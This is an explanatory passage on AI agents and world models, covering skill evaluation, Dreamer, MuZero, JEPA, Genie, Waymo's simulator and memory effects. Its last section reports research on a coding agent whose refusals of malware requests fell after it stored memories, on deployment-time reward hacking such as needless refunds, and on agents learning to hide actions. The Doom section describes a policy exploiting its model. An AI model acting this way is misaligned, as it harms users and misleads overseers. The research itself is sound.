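A model that can read a lesson may still be unable to tell whether it works. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would help an agent more. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, no better than chance. When the skills' benefits differed by at least 5 percentage points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, because it chose polished general advice over specific fixes. One of the better spreadsheet skills warned that some programs don't calculate formulas and told the agent to write in the values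 instead. A worse one told it to "resolve the contract before coding".

The judge's accuracy rose to 73.8% when it checked for an explanation of what goes wrong, a specific action to take and a list of dangerous actions to avoid, although the researchers had developed these criteria from the same set of results. In a more direct test, they gave the criteria to the models that write the skills. The new skills did better in all nine combinations they tried, by an average of 1.55 percentage points.

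## Building a world model for prediction and planning

A written skill helps an agent repeat steps that worked before. With a world model, the agent can also predict the results of untried actions and choose between them. To build such a model, developers collect experience, train an encoder to turn observations into a latent state, and train predictors for the next latent state and the reward. The agent can then search the predicted futures for a good plan or use them to practise and learn a good policy.

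### From recordings to predictions

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup 40 cm across a table and release it on a coaster. The builder starts with recordings of camera images, actions and rewards. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the recordings cover enough of how the environment behaves, so they don't have to show the task done well. If no recording contains a dropped cup, the model has little basis for predicting what a drop looks like.

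Recordings that include the actions are much scarcer than ordinary video, but a model may need only a few of them. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model on 2,541 hours of the video game Minecraft, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of image accuracy, those 100 hours of actions gave 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set gave. The model seems to learn how the world looks and changes from video alone, and to need the actions mainly to learn what the controls do.

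Three functions make up the basic model:

zₜ = enc(hₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = dyn(zₜ, aₜ)

r̂ₜ = rew(zₜ, aₜ)

The encoder, enc, turns the history h of observations and actions up to step t into a latent state z, though some models encode only the latest image. The dynamics function, dyn, takes that state and an action a and predicts the next latent state. The reward function, rew, predicts the reward r for taking the action. A hat marks a prediction. Many models predict a probability distribution over next states, because the same action can have different results.

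In a real model, the individual numbers in z may not have meanings that people can recognise. Suppose here that z holds the distance to the coaster in centimetres and whether the gripper is holding the cup. If z = (40, yes) and the action is to move 10 cm towards the coaster, dyn should return (30, yes). The function rew should return 1 if the robot opens the gripper within 2 cm of the coaster while holding the cup, and 0 otherwise.

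Training compares each prediction with the recording and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, as in the example of the drying rooms. To look further ahead, the system feeds the predicted state back into dyn with another action:

ẑₜ₊₂ = dyn(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

Researchers call a series of such predictions a rollout, and describe the agent as acting "in imagination".

### Searching for a plan or training a policy

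The cross-entropy method is one way to search. A program draws many random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and keeps the best few. It then draws new sequences similar to those and repeats. The robot in *V-JEPA 2*, a 2025 project at Meta described below, evaluates 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, so it makes 8,000 predictions to choose each movement.

A program can't look ahead forever, so it often adds an estimate V of all the reward that will follow the last predicted state. For three steps, the score of a plan is

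r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³V(ẑ₃)

With γ = 0.9, predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and a final value of 5, the score is 0.81 + 3.65, or about 4.46. Most of this score comes from V, so a plan can look good because V overestimates the rewards after it ends.

The alternative is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. The policy tries actions, the model predicts the results, and training makes the actions that led to high predicted reward more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training target for the Dreamer family of agents:

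Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ((1 − λ)V(ẑₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁)

If λ = 0, the target uses one predicted reward and relies on V for the rest. If λ = 1, it adds up the predicted rewards to the end of the rollout. Values in between blend the two, so the builder can choose how much to trust long rollouts.

Search repeats its computation at every step, but it can switch to a new goal immediately. A policy trained with the world model can then act quickly without it, but may need more training for a new task.

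### Predicting observations

Dreamer agents learn a latent state that holds enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw, apart from detail lost in compression. This gives the model something to learn from in every frame, even when rewards are rare. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports experiments that removed different training signals from an earlier Dreamer agent and showed that it depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on reward. That agent was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a specially designed curriculum, but it learned by playing for up to 100 million steps, which would hardly be feasible for a physical robot.

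Dreamer 4, the 2025 version, learned from the recorded games without playing. Hafner and his co-authors first trained a world model with 2 billion weights on the recordings. They then added parts that imitate the players' actions and predict reward on 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe. Last, they improved the policy using only rollouts from the model, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.

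Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, which Google had already trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. They also tested their own agent before it practised in imagination. Practice improved its results throughout, especially on the harder items.

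The diamond result shows that the method can work over a very long task, but not that it is reliable. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. The agent was given a fixed series of intermediate tasks. It probably needed them, because its discount factor (γ) of 0.997 reduces a reward 1,000 actions (50 seconds) away to 5% of its value. A diamond 20 minutes away would have almost no effect on the agent's first move.

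An advantage of predicting observations is that people can look at the predictions. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside the Dreamer 4 model, compared with 5 inside the best earlier model. But predicting observations also uses model capacity on scenery, a problem that Freed and colleagues addressed by removing reconstruction.

### Predicting only what affects value

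At the opposite extreme, DeepMind's MuZero was trained to predict only the reward, the long-term value and which actions a search would favour (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Its latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board, or match the board in any way that people would recognise.

MuZero chooses moves with a tree search, which branches into possible futures and spends more time on the promising ones. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, even though it had to learn its own model of each game while AlphaZero was given the rules. MuZero's searches in training took about 0.1 seconds, but its learned model worked as well as the exact rules in searches of 10 seconds per move. On Atari video games, more search helped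 less, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulated futures per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was less accurate on those games.

This approach uses capacity very efficiently, but the model may be useless for another task. If the cup robot's only reward is for reaching the coaster, its latent state can leave out how full the cup is. If the owner later asks the robot not to spill, the builder has to retrain the model. The approach also needs rewards, and most video has none.

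### Predicting the next representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the latent state that its encoder will produce from the next observation. It doesn't need rewards or a way to reconstruct images. The encoder can discard details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and keep the path of a moving object.

The danger is collapse. If the encoder turns every image into the same numbers, the next state is perfectly predictable and the model is worthless. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term to the training loss:

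L = |ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁|² + 0.1 S(Z)

S(Z) is small when the latent states in a batch, Z, form a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so it gets a high loss. The model has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a competing model built on a large pretrained image encoder, partly because it uses about 200 times fewer tokens per image.

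In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a dynamics model on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, without rewards or task labels. To set a goal, they gave the robot a picture of the desired result. The system searched for actions whose predicted latent state was closest to the encoding of that picture, so it didn't need a reward function.

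The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. In one, they compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, and with Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
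| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos took 4 minutes, although Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates. A pick-and-place attempt takes 18 actions, so planning one takes about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. This is strong evidence that predicting representations makes planning faster. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because Assran and colleagues had to adapt Cosmos to robot control themselves, and with only ten trials, chance could have affected the results considerably. The robot also placed a cup more often than it grasped one, which is odd because placing includes grasping. This is probably because the placing tasks came with two extra pictures of intermediate steps. The team also had to try several camera positions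 by hand before finding one that worked well.

V-JEPA 2 had two successors in 2026. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) improved the encoder and raised the success rate for grasping with a real robot by 20 percentage points. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept that encoder and trained dynamics models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours with actions, about a hundred times as many as V-JEPA 2 had.

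The robot received only one picture, of the final result, and had to work out the intermediate steps itself. The largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. π0.5, a leading policy that follows text instructions, achieved 5%, 0% and 53%. The comparison is loose because the two systems received their goals in different forms and π0.5 had extra training on that type of robot. But it suggests that planning works better for tasks that are rare in the training data, while imitation still works better for common ones. Smaller models, with fewer than 2 billion weights, often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

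A JEPA can also discard too much information. A still picture of a rolling cup doesn't show how fast it is moving, and *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports that published JEPA models fail to capture velocity. Representing position and motion separately fixed the problem and improved planning.

| What the model predicts | What it can discard | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Only fine detail | Learns from any video, and people can inspect the predictions | Spends capacity on scenery and is slow to search |
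| Reward, value and good actions | Everything that doesn't affect the task | Small and well suited to deep search | Needs rewards, and may fail on a new task |
| The next representation | Details that are hard to predict | Learns without rewards and plans quickly | Can collapse or lose useful details, and is hard to inspect |

The approaches are starting to merge. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) presents a Dreamer-style agent that predicts the encoder's next output, much as a JEPA does, instead of reconstructing its observations. Predicting representations looks like the best starting point for a robot with many possible goals and plenty of video, while MuZero's approach is more efficient for a single task with a clear score.

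### How errors grow

A model's mistakes add up over a rollout, whatever it predicts. If each step is independently right 99% of the time, a 50-step rollout has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of having no mistakes.

| Chance that each step is right | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right | All 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real errors aren't independent, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose every step adds an error of 1 mm and multiplies the existing error by L:

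eₙ₊₁ = L eₙ + 1

With L = 1, the error after 50 steps is 50 mm. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 mm, because small differences shrink over time, as they do when marbles released at different points in a bowl roll to the bottom. With L = 1.1, it reaches about 1.2 metres, because small differences grow, as they might for a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl. The same error per step can therefore be small enough for carrying a cup but too large for balancing it on one finger.

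One remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. In ordinary training, the model always starts from a real observation, so it never learns to recover from its mistakes. Zholus and colleagues tested this remedy with a simulated arm that had to reach around a kitchen appliance. After training on two-step rollouts, a model with 300 million weights did better than one with a billion. They then used ten-step rollouts in the last phase of training. Prediction errors fell, and planning improved steadily with more training compute. The new training also included sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not explain all of the improvement. Dreamer 4 instead adds a little noise to the past frames it reads, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

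### When a policy exploits the model

Planning also makes errors worse by choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward, which favours plans whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose every available plan is really worth 10, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 11.5 among 10 plans and about 13.2 among 1,000, even though every plan is still worth 10.

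Ha and Schmidhuber showed how far this can go in *World Models* (2018), which also included the driving game. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved at an average score of 750 over 100 games.

"World Models" recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained an encoder to reduce each image to 64 numbers. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the encoder and the network made a playable imitation of the game. An evolutionary program trained a policy with only 1,088 weights entirely inside this imitation, trying many versions and repeatedly changing the weights in the directions that helped the policy survive longer.

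In early experiments, the policy learned to exploit errors in the world model, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as optimizing "against the quirks of a neural network". It moved so that the monsters never fired during some games, and if a fireball began to form, its movements made the fireball disappear. Nothing like this is possible in Doom itself. The policy had access to the network's hidden state, so evolution could find movements that pushed the network into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions were wrong.

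The network gave a probability for each of several possible next states, and a setting called temperature controlled how randomly the program chose among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
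| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters didn't fire no matter what the player did, probably because "no new fireball" is the most likely prediction at almost any moment. With no fireballs to avoid, the policy got a nearly perfect score. In the real game, it scored slightly below random play's 210.

More randomness made the imitation harder than the real game. Fireballs moved unpredictably, and a trick that relied on one exact response from the network stopped working. The policy trained with randomness set to 1.15 scored well above 820, the best score on the public leaderboard. At 1.30, the imitation was so hard that the policy learned less, although its scores varied less from game to game.

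Policies still need real tests even when the model includes randomness. The policy that scored highest inside the model did worst in the real game, and only testing there showed that 1.15 was the best setting. Dreamer 4 adds another protection by penalizing the policy for departing from human play, which keeps it closer to situations that the model has seen. However, the policy may then miss a good strategy that no person in the recordings used.

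### Checking a model before relying on it

A builder can start by measuring prediction error at several horizons. The test gives the model the beginning of a recording it hasn't seen, together with the actions that followed, and compares its predictions with what happened after 1, 10 and 50 steps. It should also include a baseline that predicts no change, because in many recordings most of the scene stays still. The builder of the cup robot should score drops separately, since they are rare but serious.

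Errors in latent states can be compared only between models that share an encoder, because an encoder that collapsed and mapped every input to the same state would give zero error. Zholus and colleagues used the same fixed encoder for every model and found that the average error over nine steps was a good predictor of planning success. When encoders differ, a fairer test is whether physical quantities, such as the position of the cup, can still be recovered from the predicted states.

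The next check is to run the same policy in the model and in the real environment and compare the predicted reward with the real one. In the Doom experiment, the policy trained at a temperature of 0.10 scored nearly 11 times as much in the model as in the game. The builder should repeat this comparison during training and stop if the predicted reward keeps rising while the real reward doesn't. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good policy. The gap was smallest at a temperature of 1.30, but the policy trained at 1.15 scored much higher in the real game.

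Once the robot is working, replanning limits the effect of the remaining errors. The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions of its plan, looks at the result and plans again. Suppose the model predicts that the arm will move as far as commanded, but the arm moves only 90% as far. If the robot carries out a plan of four 10 cm movements without looking again, it releases the cup 4 cm short and misses the coaster. If it looks after each movement, it finds after the fourth that 4 cm remain, moves another 3.6 cm and releases the cup 0.4 cm from the target.

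Replanning works here because the robot can correct each movement with the next. It doesn't help if the model wrongly predicts that a cup will survive a fall, because the robot sees the mistake only after the cup has broken. For actions that can't be undone, the builder needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a controller that keeps the gripper closed until a sensor detects a surface under the cup.

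## Generating simulated worlds that stay consistent

The cup robot needs predictions only a few seconds ahead, and people don't need to see them. Other world models generate video that a person or an AI agent can walk, drive or fly through. The best known is Google DeepMind's Genie 3. A user types a description, such as a narrow canyon in Iceland, and then steers through the result, which runs at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). AI agents can use the same controls. Tran reports that SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent trained on commercial games, followed instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen.

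### One frame at a time

The model generates each new frame o from the description c, the frames so far and the user's actions a:

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | c, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ)

When the user presses the key to turn left, the model generates the next frame from the history and that action. It then adds the frame to the history and repeats the process. At 24 frames a second, it has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame.

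Most internet video doesn't record which keys anyone pressed. According to Tran, Genie 3 learned from such video by working out what had changed between frames and building its own set of actions from the patterns. For example, it could learn what turning left looks like from many clips in which the whole scene slides to the right.

Suppose a user faces a kitchen wall with a red clock on it, turns away, and turns back a minute later. A model that reads only the last ten seconds of frames has no record of the clock. Those frames would be the same if the clock had been blue, so by the two-histories test the model needs more memory. Without that memory, it draws a plausible kitchen wall, perhaps with a window where the clock was.

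Early systems failed in this way. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft, lost the player's location and generated a new place whenever the player looked straight up or down. Genie 2 could redraw things that had left the screen. But its worlds stayed consistent for 60 seconds at most, and the picture softened over time, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024).

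### Three ways to remember a wall

The most direct method is to keep past frames in the model's context. Earlier frames then show the model the clock, and later ones show anything that has changed. But at 24 frames per second, one minute contains 1,440 frames. If each takes 1,000 tokens, the model has to process 1.44 million tokens of context for every new frame. Builders therefore compress the frames or drop most of them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say Genie 3's visual memory lasts up to one minute, and that its consistency emerged from training rather than from a built-in three-dimensional scene. Small errors also accumulate from frame to frame, as in any long rollout.

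A system can instead store an explicit three-dimensional scene. In Gaussian splatting, for example, the scene is a large collection of small coloured blobs, and software calculates how they look from any camera. The blobs have fixed positions, so a clock made of them stays on the wall. World Labs' downloadable Marble scenes belong to this group. A stored scene can last indefinitely and takes little computing power to display, but nothing in it moves until someone adds rules for how a clock falls or a door opens, as video game makers do.

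As a compromise, software can save each frame with the camera's position and direction, then retrieve only the relevant ones. When the user turns back to the wall, the software finds old frames that show the same part of the room and puts a few of them in the model's context. After an hour there are 86,400 saved frames, but the model might read only 20. Retrieval depends on knowing accurately where the camera is. It can also return stale information, just as a search for a user's home can return the city where they used to live. If the user has taken the clock down, the model may put it back because it appears in an older frame.

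A good simulator has to remember how things looked and also predict what changed while the camera was elsewhere, since no saved frame shows those changes. If a candle was burning when the user left the kitchen, it should be shorter when she returns. A model that copies the old view perfectly would show the candle at the height it was when she left.

### The current systems

Google announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It opened the model to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Plans start at $100 a month, according to the Russian-language report *DeepMind представила Genie 4* (2026). Genie 4 generates sound and speech, and users can change the weather or add people by typing while the world is running. A separate language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the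 frames, divides a goal into steps and checks whether each step has happened.

Reports give different time limits for Genie 4. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that Genie 4's worlds stay consistent for two minutes, twice its predecessor's limit. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites Google's model page for a limit of about one minute of continuous use. It adds that Google has extended Genie 3 sessions from 60 seconds to up to three minutes. So subscribers who want longer sessions currently have to use Genie 3.

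The newer model still produces inconsistent worlds. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' observations of Google's demonstrations. A castle tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the prompt specified a rider without one. This evidence can't establish how often such changes happen, because viewers picked out the examples and Google shortened the clips.

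Popular AI suggests a better test, in which the user puts an object behind a wall, walks away, comes back and checks that the same object is in the same place, repeated over many runs. A builder could vary the absence from 5 to 60 seconds to see when memory fails. The test should also include changes the user makes, because a model may preserve a door's appearance but not the fact that the user opened it.

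Competing products serve different purposes. Runway, a video company, released GWM Worlds 2 some months before Genie 4, and The Indian Express reports that, like Genie 4, it responds to the user and generates sound. Nvidia's Cosmos is closer to robotics, and Tran describes a variant, Cosmos Policy, that outputs motor commands for robots instead of video. Marble is probably the safer choice for a film-maker who needs the same room next week, because it stores the scene. Genie suits someone who wants a world that reacts and can accept that it will soon disappear.

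### Why each user needs so much computing

A chip running a language model can usually serve many people at once, partly because each of them stops to read and type. A generated world has to keep producing frames even when the user stands still, and a late frame causes a visible stutter. Kfir Aberman of Decart, one of the companies behind Oasis, told Goldman that generating video fast enough to react was "the main unlock".

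This is why Odyssey 2 needs an entire H200 chip for each user. At up to $40,000 a chip, serving 1,000 people at once takes up to $40 million of hardware. Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds* reports that each Project Genie session also used a dedicated chip, which Google gave as a reason for the original 60-second limit.

The cost also matters to companies that test machines in simulation. A car averaging 30 miles an hour takes about 33 million hours to cover a billion miles. If one chip could simulate one car in real time for the $1.14 an hour estimated earlier, the chips alone would cost about $38 million. Simulating several cameras and other sensors would cost more. So it makes sense to generate full sensor data mainly for situations that are hard to find on real roads.

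### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, does this with a version of Genie 3. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo announced the model, called the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but cars rarely encounter tornadoes even over that distance.

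Genie 3 produces ordinary video, but Waymo's cars also rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate, for each moment, a cloud of lidar points that matches the camera images. Both are in the form that the car's own sensors would produce, so the driving software can respond as it would on the road. Its steering and braking then determine what the simulator generates next.

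Engineers can control a simulation by specifying the car's movements, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, or by describing a change, such as fog or nightfall, in words. For example, they can replay a recorded drive in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have continued. A scene reconstructed with Gaussian splatting breaks down if the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras did not record everything visible from the new route. Waymo says its model stays realistic because it can generate the missing views.

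The published examples include a tornado, a wildfire, and a flooded street with furniture floating in it. Others are more ordinary, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way or a car with furniture badly balanced on its roof. The model has also generated an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. Long scenes take a lot of compute and tend to lose quality, so Waymo built a more efficient version for slower events, such as negotiating a narrow lane.

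The model can also turn a dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most factual kind of simulation, since it starts from real footage. But a forward-facing dashcam doesn't record the traffic behind the car or take laser measurements, so the model has to invent both. Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes a simpler example, a walk around inside a 1930s photograph of migrant workers, where Genie 3 invented a convincing, period-accurate scene behind the camera.

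### What a pass in simulation proves

If the software avoids the simulated truck, engineers know that it can handle that sequence of images and laser points. To conclude that it would avoid a real truck, they also need evidence that the sensor data and the other drivers' behavior would be similar on a real road.

Realistic pictures are poor evidence of this. Tran cites a study of leading world models for driving and robotics in which cars swerved for no physical reason and objects passed through barriers. No model averaged above 3 out of 4 on the researchers' safety criteria. She also cites tests of video generators in which visual realism and physical accuracy were essentially uncorrelated. Both studies predate the Waymo World Model, so neither tested it. Waymo's announcement includes videos but no measurement of how closely they match real events.

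A company can measure this with real events kept out of the simulator's training data. It should hold out whole drives, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a simulator could score well by memorizing them. The tester gives the simulator the start of each event and the car's recorded actions, then compares the generated outcome with the real one. The tester should generate many continuations of each event, because the same start can lead to different outcomes. Across events where the car ahead brakes in 10% of the continuations, it should have braked in about 10% of the real outcomes.

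The driving software should also process the real and simulated sensor data separately. If it first detects a cyclist at 60 metres in the simulation but at only 35 metres in the recording, the simulated data are too easy, even if they look good.

As with the warning about the lift shaft, a high average can hide the errors that matter. Suppose a company holds out 1,000 events, including 20 near-collisions, and classifies one simulation of each:

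| Real events | Near-collision in the simulator | No near-collision in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 near-collisions | 12 | 8 |
| 980 others | 10 | 970 |

The simulator is right about 982 events, or 98.2%, but a simulator that never produced a near-collision would score 98.0%. This simulator missed 8 of the 20 dangerous events, which is more useful to know than its overall accuracy.

Such misses weaken a clean test record. If software completes n independent runs without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. But if the simulator would reproduce only a share s of the failures that occur on real roads, the limit becomes

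p ≤ 3 / (ns)

After 3,000 clean runs in a perfect simulator, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. With s = 0.6, the estimate from 12 of the 20 events, the limit rises to 1 in 600. Twenty events are too few to estimate s precisely, and it could easily be as low as 0.39, which gives a limit of about 1 in 390. If the engineers picked the scenarios because they were unusual, the limit applies to those scenarios, not to ordinary driving.

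Held-out recordings have two limitations. First, they show how other drivers responded to what the car did, but not how those drivers would have responded if it had done something else. A company can check that by staging the alternatives on a test track. Second, recordings are scarcest for the rare events that make a generated world attractive, such as an elephant on the road. As a partial remedy, the company can leave a whole category it has recorded, such as horses, out of Waymo-style additional training and see whether the simulator can still predict how horses move and look to the sensors. That tests how well it handles unfamiliar animals, though the original Genie 3 training would still have included videos of horses.

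### When the simulator and the car share a blind spot

In the formula, s can be zero for failures caused by a gap in the recordings used to train both the driving software and the simulator. Suppose a fleet's recordings hardly ever include a wheelchair user rolling backwards off a kerb. The software then predicts that wheelchairs will move forwards, and the simulator makes them move forwards. The software passes every simulated wheelchair test, and a million more runs would not reveal the mistake.

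The car's perception software can cause a similar problem. If the company uses it to label the recordings and it misses dark objects on wet roads, those objects will be missing from both the simulator's training labels and the answers used to score it. Held-out recordings labeled by the same software won't expose the gap, so people or independent instruments have to check at least some of those recordings.

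Building on Genie 3 should reduce the danger, because the videos it was trained on cover far more than Waymo's cars have seen. Waymo makes this argument against simulators trained only on a company's own driving data. Internet video has gaps too, since people are more likely to film a tornado than a patch of black ice, and it contains no lidar. Waymo's model has to infer how a laser would reflect from an unfamiliar object using what it learned from familiar ones, and it could generate a clear outline where a real sensor would receive almost nothing.

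Driving software trained and tested in the same simulator could also learn to rely on the simulator's flaws, as the Doom policy did. A company can reduce this risk by testing the software in a simulator built with different data and methods, on other companies' crash records, and with real objects on a track.

Failures in a generated world are therefore often more useful than passes. If the software hits the simulated truck, engineers can park a real truck across a test track and check whether the fault is in the car or the simulator. A pass gives them nothing specific to test, and the dangerous case may be one that neither system has learned to produce.

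## Checking how memory changes an AI system's behaviour

Tests before release are less informative when a system keeps learning afterwards. A company may test a language model thoroughly and never change its weights, but the assistant that handles a claim in June consists of that model plus everything it has stored since March. In the notation used earlier, the company tested π(x, ∅, g), where ∅ is an empty memory. The claimant gets π(x, R(M, x), g), where R(M, x) is what the system retrieves from its memory M for her request x. The actions can differ even though the policy π and the goal g are the same.

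### How a new belief can change a goal

Herd argues that this difference can affect a system's alignment as well as its skill. Much of what a useful memory stores is harmless, such as the belief that a report belongs in a particular folder. But an agent uses its beliefs about the world to decide how to pursue its goals, so a new belief can change what it does even if its goals stay the same.

Suppose an agent aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. After some reasoning, it stores the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. Its weights and stated values have not changed, but it now applies those values to a wider group. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes vegetarian. Another child may discover that lying gets results, and an agent could similarly learn to hide its actions.

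An agent that reflects on its beliefs and values might make them more consistent, a process Herd calls value crystallization. He thinks this could help or harm alignment. The outcome might depend on which conclusions the agent happened to reach first, or it might be predictable from the starting model. When a commenter wrote that most current alignment work would fail for such systems, Herd replied that aligning the underlying model still matters but probably leaves a gap. Blocking the harmful lessons would be ideal, but he finds them hard to separate from useful ones, because an agent has little reason to store a conclusion that would never change what it does.

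His evidence in April 2025 was mostly anecdotal, such as ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He said researchers could test the idea right away by giving simple agents a memory and watching what they came to believe. Researchers have since run experiments on how memory affects behaviour, but few of these experiments cover an agent's deeper values.

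### A coding agent that refused less often

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarised the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, covering eight types of malware. They did this once with no memory and once with the strategies in its context.

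| | No memory | With learned strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% (159 requests) | 54.4% (87 requests) |
| Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% (1 request) | 20.6% (33 requests) |

The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points without any change to the weights. The strategies came from repairing software, so a reviewer looking for advice about malware would probably have found none. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful successes fell to 13.1%, but both were still far from the original figures.

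The effect is large, but it comes from one model. The researchers also didn't test adding the same amount of unrelated text, so the strategies themselves may have weakened the refusals, or any long block of coding advice might have made the next request look like another task to complete.

### Shortcuts learned from past rewards

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from high ratings. Suppose a customer-service agent's records show that past cases ending in a refund were rated highest. The agent may conclude that refunds please customers and offer one to a customer who only asked about a delivery date. Like the month-first rule for invoices, this shortcut treats cases that need different actions as if they were the same. Shao and colleagues call it deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent pursues the rating instead of what the customer or the company wanted.

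One test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose a harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the history. In one medical case, the agent had earned good ratings for reassuring people. When a user reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

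The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The logs included a recent case in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shortcut test on 11 newer models, again with 40 cases. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the models. The last column shows the results when a safety reminder was added to the prompt.

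| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% in every field with and without memory. The reminder helped some models a great deal and made two worse in sales.

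The repetition shows that the problem was not limited to a few 2025 models. It isn't fully independent, though, because both teams worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory and shared members. Each percentage for a single model appears to come from only ten cases, and the histories were written to make the shortcut tempting. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the malware test, so the fall in refusals still needs confirmation.

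### When routine work builds up

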